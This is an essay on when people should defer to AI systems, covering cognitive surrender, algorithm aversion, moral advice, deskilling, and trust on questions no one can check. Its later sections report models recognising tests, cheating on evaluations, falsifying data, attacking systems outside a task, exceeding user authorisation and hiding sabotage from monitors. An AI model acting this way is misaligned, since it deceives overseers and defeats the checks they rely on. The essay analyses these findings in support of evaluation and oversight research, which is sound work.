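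Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Payment for correct answers and feedback improved performance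 in a later experiment but didn't eliminate the pattern.

These figures don't show that people would have done better without the chatbot. If they behaved the same way with one that was right 90% of the time, they would gain 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15, or 21 points on average. They would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time. Many participants may also have had good reason to defer, since ordinary chatbots usually solve such puzzles. But they weren't inclined to stop and check the answer, even though checking takes a few seconds. For example, if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

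People can also do badly with a good system without deferring to it too much. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever methods they normally would at home. The models alone, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

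Part of the loss came from users leaving out important details. But the models still named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, so users must often have seen a right answer and not adopted it. The models usually offered more than one possibility, and users had trouble choosing among them. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a failure to discriminate than over-reliance. Companies have since replaced these models, but a better model won't necessarily help a user who leaves out the same details. A high score on medical questions is therefore weak grounds for deferring to a system unless the testers also measured how ordinary users did with it.

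### Deferring too little

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm that does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

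At first sight, these people were doing what warranted deference requires, because they stopped when they saw a failure. But a single mistake rarely shows that the grounds for relying on a system have failed. Suppose a nurse is 90% sure that a program is right 95% of the time, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. She is right 75% of the time herself. If she sees it make a mistake on the first case she checks, the probability that it is the better kind of program drops to

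(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 60%

She should now expect it to be right 85% of the time, still well above her own 75%. If it also gets the next case wrong, her estimate falls to 75%, and she no longer has a reason to prefer its answers to her own.

Seeing the numbers may not be enough to restore her trust. After a head-on collision, Nguyen could no longer relax around other drivers, although he thought no worse of them than before. Beginning climbers often can't stop worrying even though they know that ropes almost never break. One training method has them jump off again and again until they get bored. A hospital could likewise let its nurses try a program on hundreds of old cases with known diagnoses. In later work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

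Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So a general campaign for more trust in AI, or for less, would probably push some people in the wrong direction.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas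 such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training, and wrong advice still misled them. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors would notice a failing system has to test them, and it should do so regularly, since years of deferring may weaken the skill they need. It could copy a method from airports, where X-ray machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag and supervisors record whether the screener spots it. The hospital could occasionally give its doctors an old case with a known diagnosis and a wrong recommendation, and count how many object.

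## Understanding and skill that deference does not supply

A doctor who objects to a planted wrong recommendation can usually see what is wrong with it, but someone who has only ever taken a source's word can't, even if all his beliefs on the subject are true.

### True belief, knowledge and understanding

A man who picks a chatbot because he likes its name, and happens to get the right answer, has only a true belief. Tom had good grounds for trusting a competent cardiologist, so on most accounts he knows what is wrong with his heart. Nora knows the diagnosis and also understands it, which means she grasps why it is true. She could say how the tracing would have looked if the early beats had started somewhere else.

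Understanding comes in degrees. Croce borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, in which one person's understanding can be broader than another's (they fit a fact into a larger body of beliefs), deeper (they connect those beliefs more closely) or more significant (they recognise which of those beliefs matter).

Jäger argues that the best authorities help other people understand. He calls them Socratic authorities, because Socrates improved other people's thinking while claiming to know very little. Such an authority gives learners new reasons and shows them how much weight their existing reasons deserve. Croce illustrates the point with a cook who thinks tuna tartare needs half an hour in the oven. If a chef tells him it doesn't, and he only replaces his belief with hers, he has corrected one mistake but still can't make the dish. He also needs to know that the tuna is eaten raw,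 how to cut it, and what to serve with it.

Jäger uses this argument against Zagzebski's view that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons. According to Croce, Zagzebski replies to Jäger's criticisms that replacing those reasons gives the layperson the best record of reaching the truth. She also holds that testimony can't transmit understanding. If she is right, a theory about taking someone's word can't be faulted for failing to provide understanding.

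The reply protects her theory as an account of belief, but it does not answer Jäger's main point, because people go to authorities for understanding as well as belief. Croce therefore recognises authorities of both kinds. He also uses the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's division of understanding into information, which a speaker can supply, and a grasp of how it fits together, which listeners have to develop themselves.

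A program that outputs only a diagnosis doesn't help Nora understand it. A chatbot can explain, answer follow-up questions and set exercises. It may lack the understanding that *Experts or Authorities?* requires of an expert, but textbooks lack it too, and students learn from them. The greater risk is that a fluent explanation makes a reader feel he understands when he doesn't. He can test himself by closing the chat and explaining a new case.

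### Taking moral advice

Understanding seems to matter most in ethics. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this troubling, but as Sliwa notes in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, they see nothing wrong with deferring about the tax code.

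Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that deferring damages a person's character. Her own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral understanding is a set of abilities, such as following and giving explanations of why an act is right or wrong.
2. People need it in order to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
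3. Testimony gives them moral knowledge at best.
4. So mature adults have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts".

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) answers with more ordinary cases. Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows she tends to excuse her friends, so she asks someone who isn't involved. It is hard to see anything wrong with that. People also differ in how well they recognise unfairness or rudeness, much as doctors differ in how well they read X-rays, so it makes sense to ask someone with more practice.

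Hills would say that Susan is taking advice, not deferring, because she uses what she hears to guide her own reflection. Sliwa replies that further reflection may be what Susan should avoid, because her bias could distort it again. Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, argues that counterexamples based on advice face one of three difficulties, depending on how their details are filled in. It clearly matters what Susan wants to know. If she wants to know only how upset the girl was, she is asking about psychology. But she may already know that and still wonder whether the pranks amount to bullying.

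Sliwa explains the troubling cases without blaming testimony. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance he is right to phone. Eleanor's question is controversial, and another equally sensible friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet would be in the same position if he believed whichever art expert he happened to ask.

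Sliwa is right that Hills's argument doesn't justify refusing reliable advice. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony needn't improve anyone's understanding. If Susan refuses to ask and misjudges the pranks, the new girl suffers. Hills is right that Susan still lacks something if she hears only "that's bullying", because she may not recognise the next case. But she can ask her adviser why the pranks are bullying. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener work on the question together.

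### Moral advice from a chatbot

Susan had two reasons to ask someone else: her own bias, and another person's better judgement. Neither carries over easily to a chatbot.

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments, people who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated these responses as better. An adviser who shares Susan's bias can't correct it, and one who adopts it from her description of the pranks is worse, because Susan will think she has consulted an outsider.

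The evidence on AI models' moral judgement is mixed. Dillion and colleagues found in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025) that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters may simply have liked the style. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice.

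Users may not notice how much an AI system's moral advice affects them. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people ChatGPT's arguments for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice shifted their judgements, but 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and a newer one may flatter less. Susan can still protect herself by describing the pranks without saying whose friends are involved, asking again from the new girl's point of view, and asking for the considerations on each side before any verdict. Even if the verdict changes with the wording, some of the considerations may be good.

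### Why experts should judge for themselves

If everyone in Susan's class asked the same chatbot, she would learn little more from their agreement than from one classmate's answer. Finnur Dellsén makes a related argument about experts in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. He argues that an expert gains no accuracy by making up her own mind, because for almost any question she can find a colleague at least as likely to be right. He therefore argues that thinking for oneself benefits other people rather than the thinker.

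This seems to ask experts to ignore their colleagues' opinions, which are good evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén avoids this problem by separating belief from acceptance, which is a policy of treating a claim as given in a particular context. A doctor asked for a second opinion can set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report what the tests suggest to her, even if she privately thinks he is probably right. She may also listen to his arguments, provided she assesses them herself.

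Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He compares two groups whose members have the same individual probabilities of accepting the claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so its extra agreements must all be on false claims, which makes its agreement weaker evidence.

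The second assumption does most of the work. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that each of two experts accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones:

| How the experts' judgements are related | Dependence | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Probability of truth if both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges alone | 1.36 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| One copies the other half the time | 1.68 | 72% | 12% | 86% |
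| Extra agreement only on false claims | 1.60 | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Extra agreement only on true claims | 1.60 | 76% | 4% | 95% |

The last two pairs are equally dependent, but agreement in one is much stronger evidence than agreement in the other. The problem is copying, which triples the rate of shared mistakes while raising the rate of shared successes by only an eighth. Dependence alone isn't the problem, since experts who explain good arguments to each other could resemble the pair in the bottom row. An expert who copies also leaves her own knowledge unused, including any objection that only she would have thought of.

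Dellsén's conclusion therefore holds for plain deference among competent experts, though he accepts that other benefits, such as reaching a consensus quickly, can outweigh it. A hospital can easily apply it by having two cardiologists write down their readings before they see the program's. Their agreement is then a real check on the program, whereas if they saw its answer first, they might only be repeating it.

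### What happens to skill

Judging for oneself also takes practice. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

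The study was observational, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Unless the AI was useless, this suggests something besides lost skill had changed. The result is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill the doctors lost.

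Experiments on learning give firmer evidence. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On the exam that followed, which students took without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, and the hint group did about as well as that group. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

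In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers who had asked the assistant for explanations tended to score well, but they chose how to use it and may have been keener to learn.

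AI can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic with a specially designed AI tutor and another in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests taken immediately afterwards. Together, the experiments suggest that learning with AI depends on whether the learner still does the thinking.

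### Why lost skill costs accuracy

If a program is more accurate than Nora, it may seem not to matter whether she can still read tracings. But the less skilled she is, the less her disagreements with the program can reveal about a fall in its accuracy. The table shows how often they would disagree if their mistakes are independent:

| Nora's accuracy alone | Disagreements per 100 when the program is right 95% of the time | Disagreements per 100 when it is right 60% of the time |
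|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 41 |
| 70% | 32 | 46 |
| 60% | 41 | 48 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

If her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the increase in disagreements that would alert her halves, from 14 to 7 per 100 tracings, and she would need roughly four times as many tracings to detect it. At 50% she is guessing, so her disagreements give no information about the program. A hospital could lose this safeguard and see no change in its results until the program failed.

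People can give up a skill to a tool without being worse off if the tool is dependable, its failures are easy to spot, and enough people elsewhere can still check it. Few people can work out a square root by hand, for example, and the loss does them little harm. Even under these conditions, institutions sometimes bring back a skill they had dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

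The reply doesn't cover skills people need to notice a tool's mistakes when nothing else would reveal them in time, or to work when the tool is unavailable. It also doesn't cover skills that later learning depends on, like the students' mathematics, or the ability to tell which facts about a case a system needs to be given. Moral judgement is another exception if Hills is even partly right, because a person who always gets the correct verdict from a machine still can't act on her own understanding of what makes it correct.

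Not every user has to keep all of these skills, but a hospital needs enough people who can read tracings unaided, and it has to test whether they still can. Giving them some cases without AI may not preserve the skill. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies unaided after AI was introduced, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell.

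## Deferring where no one can check the answer

Skilled readers can protect a hospital only on questions that people can answer. Suppose the program that reads Nora's tracings also recommends a drug for some patients with extra heartbeats, because it predicts the drug will prevent heart failure 30 years from now. Cardiologists can check the readings, but nobody can check the prediction in time to decide about the drug. If the program makes such predictions much better than any doctor, it may seem that the hospital should simply follow it.

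### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general rule of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that far surpass people in intelligence. According to EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the rule is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Written out in full, the argument needs a further premise:

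1. A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.
2. Where its belief differs from ours, we should adopt the one that is more likely to be true.
3. What it tells us is what it believes.
4. So we should believe what it tells us.

The third premise doesn't follow from the first, because a superintelligence that is right may not say what it thinks. One could answer that deferring isn't "feasible" until we know what the superintelligence believes. That makes the principle safer, but nobody can then apply it until they know whether the system is sincere.

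Trust in a person's word requires both competence and sincerity. Clifford asked about an informant's knowledge and judgement, but also about his veracity. Suppose a system's beliefs on yes-or-no questions are right 99% of the time, and it reports them truthfully with probability *s* and otherwise says the opposite. Its statements are then right with probability

0.99*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time on their own should prefer the system's word only if *s* is above about 70%. If the system's beliefs about a subject are right 99% of the time and it always says the opposite of what it believes, only 1% of its statements on that subject are true. If its beliefs were right only 60% of the time, 40% of those statements would be true. Greater competence therefore makes a sincere source more useful and an insincere one more harmful.

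An AI system may have no beliefs, but the distinction between competence and sincerity still applies to it. It is sincere, in the sense that matters to a user, if it gives the best answer it can find and accurately reports how it found it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a system can become more competent and less sincere at the same time. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but less reliable in explaining what it had done, and that it went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. These accounts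 give no rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

Testers can measure this kind of sincerity when they know what a system did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to answer questions that normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to admit that the tool was unavailable was ten times that of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence of progress in reporting a broken tool, but much weaker evidence about sincerity in a prediction for 30 years from now, because no tester knows what the system should have said.

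### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The hospital's 300 clean checks covered only tracings, not 30-year predictions. To trust the predictions too, the hospital has to assume that whatever makes the system good at tracings also makes it good at predictions, and that the system answers just as honestly when nobody can check.

More checks of the same kind may add no support for the second assumption. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that the system is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and sees a 10% chance that it is accurate only where it predicts a check. For simplicity, suppose a system of the first kind makes no mistakes. If a system of the second kind always identifies the questions that people will check, it will make no mistakes on them either, so the hospital's doubt stays at 10% after 300 checks or 3,000.

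The result is very different if the second kind of system is slightly worse at recognising checks. If it misses one in 100 and gets that question wrong, its chance of a clean record over 300 checks is about 4.9%. The probability that the hospital has such a system falls to

(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

Success on checkable questions supports trust on uncheckable ones if the system can't tell them apart, or if it can but has no reason to treat them differently. A student who wants to understand mathematics works as carefully on ungraded exercises as on graded ones. A student who only wants good marks doesn't, but a teacher can't identify her from her marks.

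The first condition is hard to meet for the questions that matter most. A tester may be able to make a test look like ordinary use, but a question about the year 2056 plainly can't be checked today. The case for trusting the answer then usually has to depend on the system having no reason to answer differently when nobody can check.

A sceptic could raise the same doubt about any human doctor, since a clever fraud would have a clean record too. But patients know a lot about how people behave when they think nobody is looking, and most doctors can't be sure that a lie will never be discovered. People have much less experience of AI systems, so they have to look for evidence of how those systems respond to being checked.

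### Evidence that systems recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked them which kind each was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means roughly that, given one transcript of each kind, a model has an 89% chance of rating the evaluation as more test-like. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

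These scores measure what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider the matter unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The test is also easy to distort. For example, every model tended to rate transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change which model seems most aware.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models and found internal activity in each that distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least about 94% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal activity barely predicted which answers showed it. These models are smaller than the leading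 ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it.

The leading models mention being evaluated more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time. Heidari and colleagues mention another case in which an outside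 evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

Awareness can also make bad results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, those 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target.

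OpenAI has better evidence from a simulation that closely resembled its employees' ordinary coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some unspoken awareness may remain, but it would have to be common and affect behaviour a lot to explain a gap that large.

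### When a system passes without doing the task

The evidence on whether systems have a reason to treat checked work differently is less reassuring. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or breaks the task's rules. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

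| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The tasks were all checkable in principle, but a program that only records whether a system passed can't distinguish a solution from a trick. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore a poor reason to trust a system on work that no one can check, unless somebody has looked at how it got the score.

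A system that tries to pass by any available route also resembles the student who works for marks. It does well on checked work because of the check, so its success there is weak evidence of how it will behave without a check. This is a reason to be more doubtful of GPT-5.6 Sol at first than of a calculator, but it doesn't show that the model would mislead a hospital about a drug. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a tendency that appears in coding tests may not appear in medical advice.

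### Fewer faults or fewer detected faults

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so obvious, because OpenAI had detected and reported them. If later models showed many fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. On METR's reasoning, a fall in detected faults can still count in a system's favour, but only to the extent that detection works as well as before.

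GPT-6 Astra is an example of the problem. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and it has more control over what it writes there. In some tests, the monitors missed deliberate underperformance or sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do.

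A modest loss of detection can't explain the drop from 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms. Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 81 cases, and Astra's 34 would represent at least as many only if the monitor caught fewer than about 42% of its cases. Astra therefore probably did behave better on these tasks. But if detection keeps getting worse, comparisons between later models will be less informative. OpenAI accepts that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

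Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a design called a looped Transformer, mainly because other companies might extend it until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design isn't why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. Both could be right, since the experts are mostly worried about later systems.

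### Extending deference by degrees

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an extreme form of deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, including the strategic decisions. Redwood expects people to defer on some tasks, while still checking the rest, well before they defer on all of them. It suggests several tests to guide this, but they rest on the large assumption that someone has already ruled out "scheming", in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The tests can then reveal poor judgement, carelessness and a habit of pleasing supervisors, but they aren't designed to catch deliberate deception.

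One test uses questions whose answers become known later, as with Goldman's eclipse. Redwood suggests giving ample resources to a system that nobody has trained to make forecasts, and asking it to forecast as well as it can. Because the system hasn't practised for this test, a good result is some evidence that it applies its abilities to whatever people ask of it. Testers can also use answers that people know but the system doesn't. For example, they could keep a field's later discoveries out of the system's training data and see whether it makes sound progress by itself, or compare its work with an institute's unpublished research.

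These tests directly measure competence on questions the system could not check when it answered. They are weaker evidence of competence on very long-range questions. A system that makes 200 good forecasts for next month may lack knowledge of slow changes in the heart over 30 years, and it can use the dates to identify which forecasts people will soon check.

A second approach has weak judges supervise a stronger system on questions that better judges can answer. Developers could train several copies of a system under supervisors of varying quality, then have experts with plenty of time examine each copy's work. Suppose the worst supervisors catch 60% of mistakes and the best catch 95%. If the experts find every copy about 90% accurate, the system's accuracy doesn't depend much on the quality of supervision, which is encouraging for questions where all supervision is weak. If the copy with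 the worst supervisors is only 65% accurate, it has probably learned to satisfy its supervisors rather than to answer correctly. Debate could make weak judges better, though the experiments described earlier had mixed results.

This approach is more directly relevant to uncheckable questions than forecasting is, because it measures what happens as checking gets worse. But someone still has to extend the trend beyond the hardest questions that experts can judge. Redwood notes that some projects would take people years to review, so even the more thorough check may be unavailable where developers need it most. Redwood proposes these experiments but reports no results from them.

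Outside evaluators address a different problem, which is that the developer has an interest in a good result. They can find what the developer's own tests miss. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked systems outside its assigned task, but in AISI's simulation it did so in 12% of runs under the looser instructions. The two tests differed in many ways, and neither measures behaviour in ordinary use. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable an impression.

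The evaluators' independence is also limited. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thinks that without deep access to a company's internal systems, nobody can tell whether models are merely getting better at avoiding detection. And if no one can check a model's answer, bringing in outside evaluators doesn't change that.

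### The costs of refusing and the case for waiting

Refusing to defer can cost lives. Suppose the heart drug would prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients if the system's prediction is right and cause 30 if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is right, following the system saves lives on average when

20*p* > 30(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 60%. A hospital that is 90% confident in the prediction and still refuses gives up an average of 15 lives per 1,000 patients. Refusal can also hold back knowledge, because researchers who ignore every claim they can't yet check won't run the experiments that would have confirmed some of them. To run those experiments, they only need to think a claim is likely enough to be worth testing, even if they don't believe it.

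People need more confidence in a system when a mistake would be worse. If a mistake would be irreversible and 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, they should follow the system only if they are more than 99.9% confident. Even the hospital whose doubt fell to 0.5% after 300 clean checks would be well short of that. So a person can reasonably follow a system's advice about a drug but refuse to follow the same system on a decision that nobody could undo.

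Waiting is most valuable when people use the time to learn something. Redwood thinks careful testing would be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months for it, and much easier with a few years. It would strongly prefer to get the extra time. If that isn't possible, it thinks the best option is probably to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because people can oversee them more easily. It also warns against putting off deference while continuing to build more capable systems, because people would then face the same decision later with systems they understand less well.

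OpenAI itself has made part of the case for waiting. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier report in which the company said that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of its faults and to train later models from the same base. The delay is more useful if the company finds the cause than if it only trains the model until the faults stop appearing in its tests.

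People can also accept a system's opinion about what is true without giving it control over what happens. Redwood wants AI systems to remain open to correction and shutdown, and wants people to decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The hospital could likewise accept the prediction about the drug, offer the drug first to the patients with the most to gain, and keep the power to stop if their hearts get worse.
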